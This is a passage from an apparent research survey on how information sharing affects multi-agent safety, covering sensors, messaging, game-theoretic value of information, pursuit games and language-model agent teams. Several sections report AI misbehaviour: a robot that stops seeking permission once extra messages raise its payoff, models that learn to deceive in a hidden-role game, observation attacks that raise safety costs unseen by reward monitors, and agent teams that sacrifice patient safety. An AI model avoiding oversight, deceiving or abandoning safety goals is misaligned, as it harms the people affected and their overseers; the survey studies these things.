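If agents must also learn what to communicate, the problem is again intractable in general. Liu and colleagues find quasi-polynomial-time algorithms for several cases in which, roughly, an agent whose information depends on another agent's action also knows the information that action was based on. For example, if agent A's movements affect what agent B's scanner detects, B must know what A had observed when A chose to move.

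However, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* that agents can reach an approximate equilibrium without communicating if each agent's movements and observations depend only on its own state and actions. The agents may still affect one another's rewards, as when two robots lose a point for being in the same place. The theorem covers teams with a shared reward and some games with mixed interests. It assumes that old information quickly loses its relevance, so that a short memory is enough, and that the agents explore sufficiently.

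In their algorithm, each agent repeatedly estimates its best response to the others' current behaviour and moves its policy part of the way towards it. If all the agents switched completely, they might keep changing policies without settling, like two people who keep stepping aside in the same direction. The algorithm's running time, unlike that of Liu and Zhang's algorithms, does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. But the theorem does not apply to most collision-avoidance tasks with sensors, because a robot that detects other robots violates the assumption about observations.

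These results concern how hard it is to find policies that earn a high reward. None of them includes a separate safety budget, so they bear on safety only if the reward penalizes harm.

### Sensors and messages outside the simulator

A simulator has every robot's exact position and can pass it directly to all the others. Real sensors provide less information. Hao notes that a robot arm can block its own camera's view of an obstacle. Liu and Zhang point out that when cars in the same fleet exchange reports about the road, the information may arrive late.

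Training an agent with better information than it will have in use can be dangerous. Take the robot that shares a crossing with the floor cleaner and is allowed at most 0.05 collisions per round. If it trains with a perfect sensor, it learns to go whenever the reading is clear. With a real sensor that misses the cleaner half the time, it will then average 0.1 collisions per round, twice the limit. A robot trained with the real sensor could learn to stay within the limit.

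Benchmarks should simulate the sensors the robots will have, including their range, blind spots, errors and delays. This may mean giving agents more information about one another. In MultiGoal, for example, the documented sensors detect vases but not the other robot.

If sensors can't reach far enough, messages may replace them. A robot that broadcasts its position at every step gives the others the same information as a perfect position sensor, provided the robots can locate themselves on a common map. But broadcasts don't help robots avoid a floor cleaner without a transmitter or a robot whose transmitter has failed.

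Messages triggered by predicted risk, as in Co2PO, are a poorer substitute because the sender has to recognise the danger first. Suppose A and B are approaching each other in the corridor at 2 m/s. They need to notice each other at 4.5 metres, but their sensors reach only three metres, so a warning that A sends when it detects B comes too late. A could learn to send a warning whenever it enters a risky stretch of corridor, but regular broadcasts of its position would be more informative. The speed-limit tasks do not test this weakness because all the agents are parts of one body.

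### Removing the problem under test

A cooperative team whose members immediately share everything they observe faces the same problem as a single controller. In Garber and colleagues' game, if one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make every decision without reducing the payoff. Full sharing would therefore defeat the purpose of a benchmark that tests whether agents can infer one another's plans or decide what to communicate. Gessler and colleagues hid the recipe from some cooks in Overcooked for this reason.

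This is a good reason to hide information in a test of communication, but not in every test of safety. If agents that can't detect each other collide, they may have coordinated badly, or the task may have made some collisions unavoidable. Agents that share their positions also still have to coordinate. Two robots with a perfect view of a crossing need to decide which goes first, and the air taxis in Choi and colleagues' study had near-collisions even though they observed one another from far away.

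A designer can offer the same task with and without shared positions and report the results separately. The results with shared positions show how well agents act on good information. The difference between the two sets of results shows how well conventions, inference or messages make up for not having it.

### Safety properties outside the objective

The second step of the argument guarantees only that the best achievable value of the team's objective will not fall. A safety property that the objective leaves out may get worse even as that value rises. Garber and colleagues study whether an AI defers to a person who can switch it off. An AI with almost any goal may have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In their game, the AI defers by waiting for the person's decision.

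The following example has the same structure as one of theirs. A delivery robot knows whether it is carrying blood, meals or linen, and a nurse knows what the ward needs. All twelve combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff to both of them if the robot enters the ward, where an unneeded delivery gets in the way. If the robot stays out, the payoff is zero.

| The ward needs | Robot carries blood | Robot carries meals | Robot carries linen |
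|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | +3 | −5 | −2 |
| Meals | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| Linen | −5 | −5 | +3 |
| All three | +5 | +5 | +5 |

If the robot can't send messages, its best policy is to always wait. The nurse then lets it in only when the ward needs everything, and the average payoff is 15/12, or 1.25.

Now suppose the robot can send one of two messages. If it still always waits, using one message for blood and the other for meals or linen, the average is 19/12, or about 1.58. If it instead uses the messages to distinguish blood from meals and takes linen in without asking, the average rises to 20/12, or about 1.67. Confusing blood with meals lowers the average a lot, so it makes sense to reserve the messages for them and accept an occasional unneeded delivery of linen.

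With three messages, the robot can always report its load and wait for the nurse's decision, and the average payoff rises to 2.

| Messages to choose from | Best average payoff | How often the robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| One, which conveys nothing | 1.25 | Always |
| Two | 1.67 | Two-thirds of the time |
| Three | 2.00 | Always |

More communication never lowers the best payoff, but going from one message to two makes the robot defer less. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which the AI goes from always deferring to deferring arbitrarily rarely. (With the payoffs they print, always deferring is equally good when there are two messages. The numbers above avoid this tie.)

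Better observations can have the same effect. In another of their examples, an AI can run one of two types of code on a person's computer, and whether the code works depends on the version of the operating system. When the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best to ask before running either type. When the person knows the full number, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but to get it the AI runs one type without asking. If it always asked, the average would be 1.17.

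The model has a single decision, a perfectly rational person, identical payoffs for both players and no penalty for asking permission. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The examples still show that a higher shared payoff does not guarantee more deference.

A designer who cares about deference can make it a constraint. Suppose the robot may never enter without permission. The best payoffs with one, two and three messages are then 1.25, 1.58 and 2. Extra messages again do no harm, and with two messages the rule lowers the average payoff by only 0.08. But a constraint can protect only properties that the designer has thought of and can measure. A benchmark that recorded only the payoff would count the second message as an improvement, even though it leads the unconstrained robot to stop asking permission for a third of its deliveries.

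## Information asymmetry between agents with opposing interests

The argument for sharing information in a team starts from the team's ability to ignore whatever it receives. An agent with an opponent can ignore information too, but it may be unable to convince the opponent that it has done so. An opponent that knows what the agent can observe may change its behaviour, and this can leave the agent worse off than if it had observed nothing.

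### A card game in which knowledge costs money

*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) describes a game that it credits to Bassan and colleagues. A card is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 announces a guess about its colour, and Player 2 hears the guess before making their own. If the guesses match, each player receives $2. Otherwise, the player who is right receives $6 and the other nothing.

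When neither player has seen the card, Player 2's best move is to name the colour Player 1 didn't. One of them is then right, and each averages $3. When both have seen the card, both name the true colour and each receives $2, a dollar less than the average when neither has seen it.

The same payoffs imply that Player 1 loses a dollar even if only Player 1 sees the card. Player 2 knows that Player 1 has seen it, expects a true answer and copies it. Lying would not help Player 1, who would earn the same $2 if Player 2 copied the lie and nothing if Player 2 contradicted it.

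| Who sees the card | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | $3 | $3 |
| Both players | $2 | $2 |
| Player 1, and Player 2 knows this | $2 | $2 |
| Player 2, and Player 1 knows this | $1 | $4 |
| Player 1, in secret | $6 | $0 |

Player 1 would gain by promising to ignore the card and guess at random, but Player 2 has no reason to believe the promise. If Player 2 did believe it and went back to contradicting, Player 1 could use the card to win $6 every time. To make the promise credible, Player 1 needs a way to prove that it has not looked at the card.

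*Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) studies games in which one player can pay for a chance to learn the other's move. In one of the games, making this information cheaper lowers the buyer's payoff, because the opponent switches to a safer move to avoid being exploited. The buyer would rather commit to ignoring the information, but cannot ignore it after seeing it.

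*On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) shows that a well-informed player can earn less than a poorly informed rival, because the player who knows more about the situation may be less certain of what the rival will do. This result compares two different players, so it does not establish that information harms the player who has it. That would require comparing the same player with and without the information, and the well-informed player might have earned even less without it.

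### Worse off but safer

An agent can also lose by observing its opponent's move. In an example from *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014), two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. If one firm observes the other's output before choosing its own, the other can produce a lot, knowing that the observer will respond by producing less. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production is free. Firms that choose simultaneously make 4 units each and earn 16 each. If one observes the other's output first, the observed firm makes 6 units and earns 18, while the observer makes 3 and earns 9.

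Robots owned by rival firms can face the same problem at a crossing. Suppose a robot gets 3 points if it goes while the other waits, 1 if it waits while the other goes, and 2 if both wait and then sort out the order. If both go, they crash and each loses 10. Without sensors or a convention, identical robots reach an equilibrium in which each goes with probability 1/12. On average, each gets about 1.92 points per meeting, and they crash once in 144 meetings.

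If robot B has a sensor and robot A knows about it, A drives straight in because B will detect it and brake. B's payoff falls to 1, but the robots no longer crash, so a benchmark for competing agents has to report payoffs and safety separately. However, if the sensor misses A in more than one meeting in 144 and B then drives on, the robots crash more often than they did without it.

### Information that everyone receives

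Information can also have a large private value and no value to the group. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, considers a community of identical people who trade claims to next year's corn. Each will have 200 units in one state of the world, which has a probability of 0.6, and 80 units in the other. A person who secretly learns which state will occur can sell the claims that are about to become worthless and buy the others. This raises the person's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if the person also speculates before the news comes out. The gain comes from the other traders. If everyone learns the state at once, prices change, but nobody's consumption does, and expected utility stays at 9.54.

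Announcing information can do harm. Suppose one farmer will harvest 200 units in a wet year and 80 in a dry one, a second farmer expects the reverse, and both kinds of year are equally likely. Before they know the weather, they can agree to pool their harvests and have 140 units each. After an accurate forecast, the farmer who expects the larger harvest has no reason to agree. Hirshleifer argues that cautious people would pay to keep the news secret until they had traded. The conclusion weakens if they can also use the news to decide what to plant.

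### When information is guaranteed to help

In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, extra information never lowers the equilibrium payoff of the player who receives it. *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) gives this as one reason for studying such games. The equilibrium payoff is the most a player can guarantee against any opponent. A player with extra information can still use its old strategy, which guarantees at least the old payoff even if the opponent knows about the information.

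Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend a theorem by Pęski that gives the exact condition under which a change in who knows what is good for a player in every zero-sum game. Roughly, the change must amount to improving that player's information, worsening the opponent's, or both. This result does not apply to the card game because it is not zero-sum. The players receive $4 in total when they agree and $6 when they differ, so they can both lose.

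For games that are not zero-sum, *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan et al., 2003) proves that information benefits all players if one achievable combination of payoffs is at least as good for everyone as any other. A team with a shared reward meets this condition, but the card game does not, because each player would most like to be the only one who is right. The condition is also necessary in the sense that, for any set of achievable payoffs that violates it, there is a game with those payoffs in which some player prefers an equilibrium with less information.

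Secrecy can also protect an informed player. In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) argues that the apparent harm from extra information comes from comparing two different games. If both situations belong to one larger game, a player who learns more while the others' information stays the same cannot be worse off. In the card game, a secret look raises Player 1's average to $6 because Player 2 continues to contradict.

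Suppose two teams have trained against each other, and an experimenter gives one of them a new sensor. If only that team retrains, its opponents behave as before, and the sensor cannot hurt an ideal learner. If both teams retrain, the opponents can adapt to the sensor. Comparing the team's performance in the two cases shows how much the opponents' adaptation affects it.

As with teams, none of these guarantees covers harms that the payoffs leave out, such as accidents caused by driving closer to an opponent to win.

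### Striking an opponent and being caught by one

A safety benchmark with opposing agents also has to specify whose conduct each constraint measures. A designer cannot expect opponents to follow a joint plan, so a constraint tests an agent fairly only if the agent can satisfy it whatever the opponent does.

An agent can follow a rule such as "do not strike the opponent" without the opponent's cooperation. For example, a courier robot racing a rival for a parcel can brake before hitting it, provided that the robot detects the rival in time and the rule ignores contact that the rival causes. If the robot could not observe the rival, it would find the rule much harder to follow without giving up the race. Under such a rule, the case for letting agents sense each other is therefore about as strong for opponents as for teammates.

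The rule "do not be caught" is different because the opponent is trying to cause the violation. An evader cornered by three faster pursuers has lost, but it hasn't necessarily done anything dangerous. Sun and colleagues observe in their work on MatrixWorld that one side may intend a collision that the other does not expect, so the right penalty depends on the case.

One way to be fairer to the evader is to consider where it was before the capture. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) studies cooperative agents that may be in states from which no policy can stay safe. Its algorithm pursues reward in states where it has found a way to stay safe and tries to minimise violations elsewhere. A designer could apply the same idea to pursuit by using the backward calculation described earlier to find the positions from which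 the evader can always escape. A capture would then count as an error only if the evader had left such a position through its own choice.

### Cops and an invisible robber

Pursuit games on networks show how much visibility matters when all the other rules stay the same. In *cops and robber*, the cops choose their starting points on a network, and then the robber chooses one. In every round, each cop moves to a neighbouring point or stays put, and then the robber does the same. The cops win if one of them reaches the robber's point.

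Dereniowski et al. (2015), in *The complexity of zero-visibility cops and robber*, note that one cop can catch a visible robber on any tree (a connected network without loops). The cop moves towards the robber in every round. Only one route connects them, so the robber cannot get past the cop and eventually reaches a dead end.

One cop may not be enough to catch an invisible robber. For example, on a tree with a centre and three arms of two points each, the cop has to visit the tip of every arm, because the robber may be waiting there. While the cop is at one tip, a robber in another arm has time to cross the centre into an arm the cop has already searched. Two cops can guarantee a capture if one guards the centre while the other searches.

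In *Limited Visibility Cops and Robber*, Clarke, Cox and colleagues (2017) study cops that see the robber only within ℓ steps and share what they see. The robber always sees the cops. Seeing farther never increases the number of cops required. But for any fixed ℓ, some trees require two cops, some three, and so on without limit. To build a tree that requires k + 1 cops, Clarke and colleagues connect three trees that each require k cops to a new central point by paths of 2ℓ + 2 steps. They prove that every tree requiring k + 1 cops contains one built this way, so the construction also gives the size of the smallest such tree.

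| How far the cops see | Smallest tree requiring 2 cops | Smallest requiring 3 cops | Smallest requiring 4 cops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 13 points | 49 points | 157 points |
| 2 steps | 19 points | 73 points | 235 points |
| 3 steps | 25 points | 97 points | 313 points |
| The whole tree | None | None | None |

On a tree, the additional cops are needed only to find the robber, because any cop that has seen it can catch it alone. On other networks, visibility can matter far more or not at all. If every point is connected to every other, one cop that can see one step away is enough, but if the cops see nothing, there must be at least half as many cops as points. On a network of 100 points, one step of vision therefore replaces 49 cops. On a ring of four or more points, two cops are needed whether they see one step or the whole ring, because the robber can evade a lone cop forever.

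Cops can also learn from not seeing the robber. On a ring of five points, a cop who can see one step away sees three points at the start and a fourth after moving. If the robber has not appeared, it must be at the fifth. Cops need memory to use such clues, and their best plan may involve letting the robber back into places they have already searched. Clarke and colleagues describe trees on which two cops can succeed if they allow this, but three are needed if they never do.

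A designer can calculate some of these effects before training any agents. *Capturing an Invisible Robber using Separators* (2025) cites a linear-time algorithm that finds the number of cops needed to catch an invisible robber on a tree. Kehagias, Mitsche and Prałat (2014) define a "cost of visibility" to measure how much harder the cops' task becomes when they cannot see the robber. They also distinguish a robber that tries to escape from a "drunk" one that moves at random.

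The cop numbers are the team sizes needed to guarantee capture of the best possible evader, so a smaller team of trained pursuers might still catch a trained evader most of the time. The cop numbers also show why capture is a poor measure of the evader's safety, because blinding the pursuers can turn certain capture into likely escape without any change in the evader's behaviour.

### Predators and prey in a particle world

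Lowe, Wu and colleagues used a predator–prey task in 2017 to test learning in mixed settings. The task belongs to the same family as the particle worlds that Tessera and colleagues studied. In the standard version in the PettingZoo library, three predators chase one faster prey around two obstacles. Each agent receives its own position and velocity, and the relative positions of the obstacles and all other agents, however far away they are.

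The predators' and prey's observations differ only in velocities. Each predator also receives the prey's velocity, for a total of 16 numbers. The prey receives 14 numbers because its observation excludes the predators' velocities, which it would need memory to estimate.

This asymmetry is small compared with hiding an agent's position, so the standard task provides little evidence about how doing so would affect pursuit. An experimenter could test this by limiting the predators' view in one experiment and the prey's view in another, while keeping their speeds unchanged.

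The task does not test safety as it stands, because predators earn reward by touching the prey and receive no penalty for bumping into each other. Sun and colleagues criticise the lack of a penalty. A designer who wanted to measure safety could add one for these collisions, which predators have enough information to avoid.

### Bargaining with private information

Hiding information from opponents has its own dangers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., February 2025) lists information asymmetry as one of seven factors that can cause groups of AI agents to fail. It discusses three ways this can happen: agents with compatible goals may miscoordinate because they can't communicate enough, agents with competing goals may fail to reach a bargain that would benefit both, and some agents may deceive others.

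The bargaining problem can arise even when an agreement would benefit both agents. Suppose robot A would gain 9 by entering the corridor first and can offer robot B a payment to wait. Waiting costs B either 2 or 8, with equal probability, and only B knows which. An offer of 8 always succeeds and leaves A with 1. An offer of 2 succeeds half the time and leaves A with 3.5 on average. A therefore offers 2, and in half of all cases the robots fail to agree, although both would have gained from a price between 8 and 9. If both then enter the corridor, they could collide.

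B can't solve this by announcing its cost, because it would always claim that waiting costs 8. If A could verify the cost, for example by reading B's delivery schedule, the robots would always agree. A's average gain would rise to 4, and B would be no worse off. Between competitors, a sensor or a verified record can be more useful than a message with the same content, because the sender may benefit from lying.

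### Why tests of deception need secrets

An agent deceives another by causing it to believe something false. If every agent observes all the relevant facts, no agent can deceive another about them. A benchmark for deception therefore has to give some agents private facts or hidden roles, and revealing these to the other agents would remove the behaviour under test.

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) turns the party game of that name into a test for language models. Most players are crew members who complete tasks, but a few are impostors who try to kill the crew without being identified. The players discuss what they have seen and vote on whom to expel. Impostors know their own roles, but crew members do not know who the impostors are, so impostors have a reason to lie and crew members have a reason to look for lies.

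Among the 18 models the study compared, those trained with reinforcement learning tended to be much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. The experimenters also knew from the hidden roles who had a motive to lie, and they used this to test lie detectors that read a model's internal activity. Simple detectors trained on other examples of dishonesty scored above 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

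These results measure agents' ability to deceive more than their inclination to do so, because deception is part of the impostor's role. Experimenters also need to see information that is hidden from the players. A designer can keep the roles secret within the game and still record every role, observation and message for the people who judge the agents' conduct.

### Opponents that alter observations

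An opponent may also interfere with what agents observe. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) tested trained cooperative agents against an outside attacker that could slightly alter their observations. The agents controlled parts of a robot body, a simulated hand or cars at an intersection. The attacker aimed to raise the safety cost without lowering the reward.

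On the hand task, the experimenters altered the observations of up to three of the six agents. For teams trained with MACPO, one of the constrained algorithms described earlier, the average cost roughly doubled, from 66 to 130. For teams trained with MAPPO-Lagrangian, it rose from 0 to 21. Two other algorithms also had much higher costs. The average reward did not fall in any of these cases, and for one algorithm it rose by about 8 per cent. Agents often give up some reward to stay safe, so an attack that makes them less careful can leave the reward unchanged or raise it.

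In the strongest attacks, the attacker knew the agents' policies and the full state, which a real opponent might not. But random noise in three agents' observations raised the MACPO team's safety cost almost as much, to 129, while its average reward fell from 526 to 497, less than the usual variation between runs. An operator who monitored only the reward could therefore miss an ordinary sensor fault as well as an attack. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the safety cost the agents predict with the cost they incur, and looking for cases where the cost rises while the reward stays normal.

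## Information shared among language-model agents

Language-model agents mostly observe text. An agent that helps write software, for example, receives its instructions, the files it opens, the output of the tools it runs and any messages from other agents. This text is the agent's *context*, and the model chooses the agent's next action based only on it.

### Context as observation

The designer of a team sets the observation function by deciding what enters each agent's context. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's observation as its local view of the environment plus the messages sent to it in the previous round. A private message adds to one agent's observation, while a group chat adds the same text to everyone's. A file in a shared folder becomes part of an agent's observation only when the agent opens it. The context also holds as much of the agent's history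 as the software keeps.

In many teams, a manager agent divides the task and writes instructions for the other agents. The manager therefore controls part of the observation function and may leave out information another agent needs. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tests whether models can work out what each role needs to know and write instructions that include it.

### One model that knows everything

An early experiment compared the same conversations with and without private information. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, both now long outdated, to play pairs of characters in 90 social scenarios. Each character had a goal, such as buying a chair for $80, and some secrets. The experiment had three modes:

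- **Script:** one model knew everything about both characters and wrote the whole conversation.
- **Agents:** a separate model played each character and knew only that character's goal and secrets.
- **Mindreaders:** separate models played the characters, but each also knew the other's goal and secrets.

Each model produced 450 conversations per mode, and GPT-4 rated how well the characters achieved their goals. Both models scored higher in the script and mindreader modes than as separately informed agents. When the characters had to find a mutual friend, mindreaders did about as well as the script, so the missing information explains most of the agents' difficulty. When they bargained over a price, mindreaders did significantly worse than the script, even though they knew the other side's limits. In script mode, the single writer always brought the characters to a deal, whereas separate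 agents tended to walk away when agreement looked unlikely.

*Resonant Minds* (2026) includes a similar comparison with a newer system. The all-knowing script was again better at achieving the characters' goals but poor at keeping their secrets.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested a related question on 65 group decisions. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes West City and East Town look better. But one agent knows that a dam is about to release water, and another knows that the river is already just below the bridge to West City. The other two have facts showing that a burning area blocks the way to East Town. The group must combine these facts to see that it should take the driveway to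 North Hill.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. The groups could use a fact once someone mentioned it, but they seldom asked what others knew. Nobody had told them their information differed. Li and colleagues selected most of the tasks because GPT-4.1 usually solved them with all the facts and usually failed with only one agent's share. This selection guarantees a large gap before discussion, at least for GPT-4.1, but discussion could still have closed it.

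### What helps agents use divided information

MASBench tests three ways of helping agents whose information is incomplete: memory, rules for writing messages, and *routing*, which determines who writes to whom. Its reasoning tasks divide the evidence for a question between two agents so that neither can answer alone. In one task, the agents had to say which of two authors won more of certain awards. Without message rules, the first agent found no awards for one author in its own documents, assumed there were none and gave the wrong answer before its partner had written anything. The message rules required it to ask a question first, and its partner then supplied four awards that decided the answer. Across 300 such tasks, the rules raised each model's average score by 1.5 to 28 per cent and cut the amount of text exchanged by 45 to 73 per cent.

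In the grid-world tasks, four to eight agents collect wood, sand and stone and take them to warehouses within 50 rounds. Each agent observes only a small area around itself. The table shows average scores, where 100 equals the score of a conventional planning program that has the whole map.

| Version | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-v3.2 | Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory or messages | 42.6 | 23.9 | 18.6 | 38.7 |
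| Memory | 50.7 | 25.8 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| Memory, messages to random teammates | 53.9 | 26.3 | 54.2 | 53.2 |
| Memory, agents choose when and to whom to write | 59.0 | 28.6 | 59.0 | 59.8 |
| The same, with a fixed message format | 60.7 | 30.4 | 60.1 | 62.1 |

Messages to random teammates added at most about 4 points to what memory achieved. Letting agents choose when to write and to whom added another 2 to 7 points, although they sent about a third less text. As with Co2PO's shared board, more communication was not always better.

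Messages can also mislead an agent that has better information of its own. In one run, a teammate reported that a warehouse had room for sand. An agent carrying sand later arrived and observed that the warehouse had no room left for it. The agent dismissed this newer observation as a delay in the system, tried to unload and failed. A robot would make the same mistake, with worse consequences, if it trusted an old message about an empty corridor over its own scanner.

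Chu and colleagues compare ways of handling incomplete information, but they do not compare agents that have incomplete information with agents that have complete information. Their scores also do not measure safety separately. Their results therefore help a designer choose a communication system but do not show how much safety the agents lose by observing less.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only whether agents received one piece of information. Nine agents each had to send a job to site A, which could complete six, or site B, which could complete two. Earlier reports had described A as having no capacity. The experimenters either withheld or shared a record showing that A had since completed a job. Sharing the record brought agents back to A, but in one setup all nine went there in each of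 24 runs. Six jobs succeeded and B went unused, although eight jobs could have succeeded. The agents, like the identical robots at the crossing, had nothing to tell them apart. Agents that share a log may also need a convention, such as numbering themselves and sending the last two to B.

### When nobody is responsible

Agents can also fail to act on information that all of them could obtain. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

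No program could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the agents gave up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient.

Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 for two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference, at 3 points, so a model's results on one task did not predict how its teams would behave on another.

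Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. Neither a group chat where everyone could share information nor having agents review one another's work reliably made teams as safe as single agents. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, helped more than either. Having the manager write a document of safety requirements for the whole system did too, though to a lesser extent. Each worked unevenly alone, and combining them was the most reliable.

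To find out why, they used another model to check whether any agent in each run had tested the complete program, noticed it was harming patients and tried to fix it. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, and how much of that gain these three behaviours statistically account for.

| Arrangement | Gain (percentage points) | Share of gain explained |
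|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5, not statistically significant | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 | 62% |

The comparison with the safety lead is good evidence about responsibility, because the lead received a duty and the authority to act on it but no additional patient data. Every agent could already read the shared files and run the program, so any of them could have discovered the missed cases. The safety document is closer to a change in observation, because it gave programmers information about goals that their own assignments might not have mentioned. It seems to have made their decisions more cautious without making them test the program more often.

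The percentages are less certain than the gains. The experimenters assigned the arrangements but not the behaviours, so runs in which agents tested the program may have differed in other ways. The model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the difference for only one model. The agents in both tasks shared the same goals, so the study can't show what happens when their incentives differ.

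### An agent for each user

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people but share a resource. They compared one coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios and up to five models. When the users were researchers sharing a computing budget, coordinators running on Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 30 per cent for teams that could exchange messages and 7 per cent for teams that could not.

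This comparison changes several things at once. The coordinator receives every request, is the only agent responsible for setting priorities, and has no single user to favour. Any of these differences could explain a lower score for the team. But in some scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues also changed the information or the responsibilities separately.

In a fully booked clinic, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients and rebook the routine patients this displaced. In half the scenarios, each urgent patient gave all the relevant facts in one call. In the other half, the facts were spread over two to five calls, which could reach different agents. The table shows how often both the urgent patient and the displaced patient got suitable appointments.

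| Model | Facts together: coordinator | Facts together: team | Facts scattered: coordinator | Facts scattered: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Scattering the facts also made the task harder for some coordinators, so the useful measure is how much the team's disadvantage grew. It grew from 4 to 36 points for GPT-5.6-sol, which suggests that its agents had trouble combining the facts, but it hardly changed for Opus 5. For 80 per cent of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed in the scattered scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Those agents often booked a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment. With stricter instructions about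 booking and about acting on facts heard from other callers, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 95.3 per cent of all scenarios, up from 70.5 per cent.

Opus 5 teams in the clinic succeeded more often without direct messages (81.0 per cent of cases) than with them (69.5 per cent). Without messages, the agents could still learn about one another's work because they could all read the shared calendar and patient notes.

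A different problem arose when personal assistants placed group orders and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The assistant placing the order had been sent the request in 94 to 99 per cent of completed team runs, but had it in context in only 47 to 67 per cent. In the other runs where the request was sent, the message was still waiting when the assistant checked out. A designer who examined only the message log would wrongly conclude that the assistant had observed the request in those runs.

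Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with one change at a time. With Opus 5, the assistants honoured the request in 45.5 per cent of plain reruns. The figure was similar, at 47.4 per cent, when only a designated lead could check out, but rose to 73.1 per cent when checkout was blocked until the assistant had read its messages. Here the lack of information mattered more than the lack of a leader, although the block may also have helped by slowing the assistants down.

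With the shared computing budget, by contrast, Claude teams of every size did better with a lead. The lead's instructions to create as much total value as possible also gave the team a common aim, so this result doesn't separate the effect of responsibility from the effect of incentives. An experimenter could test incentives directly by keeping the separate agents and their information the same and changing only whether each agent is told to serve its own user or the whole group.

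### When sharing is the violation

In all these tasks, agents were free to share whatever they knew, but an agent that works for a lawyer, a doctor or a private client often has to keep some information confidential. If it tells another agent about a client's illness, the disclosure is itself a harm, even if it helps the team do its task better.

A benchmark can represent privacy by penalizing the agents whenever one of them receives information that its user has no right to know. This rule is an inter-agent constraint, because whether a message violates it depends on who receives it. The argument that a team should share everything then no longer applies, because it assumes that sending information carries no penalty. A good team would finish its task without such disclosures, unlike players in hidden-role games, who try to uncover secrets.

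An agent can always obey a confidentiality rule by saying nothing. To obey it and still say anything useful, the agent has to know which facts are confidential and who may receive them. *PiSAs* (2026) therefore labels each piece of information by whether it is appropriate for the task and which users may have it. Even leading models did not reliably withhold information from unauthorised users.

The designer can also break the rule before any agent acts. If a clinic's software copies every conversation into a log that all agents read, each patient's agent receives the other patients' details. Telling the agents afterwards to be discreet does not undo the disclosure. *AgentLeak* (2026) shows why a benchmark has to check internal channels as well as final answers. Teams of agents leaked private information in their final answers less often than single agents did (27.2 per cent compared with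 43.2 per cent), but the figure for teams rose to 68.9 per cent when the count included internal channels such as messages between agents.

### Two assistants schedule a meeting

Suppose Ana's assistant and Ben's assistant have to arrange a one-hour meeting in a day with eight possible slots. Ana is free at 11, 3 and 4 o'clock, and has a hospital appointment at 10. Ben is free at 10, 11 and 4. The assistants could proceed in three ways:

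| What Ana's assistant sends | Meeting time | What Ben's assistant learns |
|---|---|---|
| Her full calendar | 11 | All eight slots, and that she has a hospital appointment |
| A list of free and busy slots | 11 | All eight slots, but no reasons |
| Yes or no to each proposed time | 11 | That she is busy at 10 and free at 11 |

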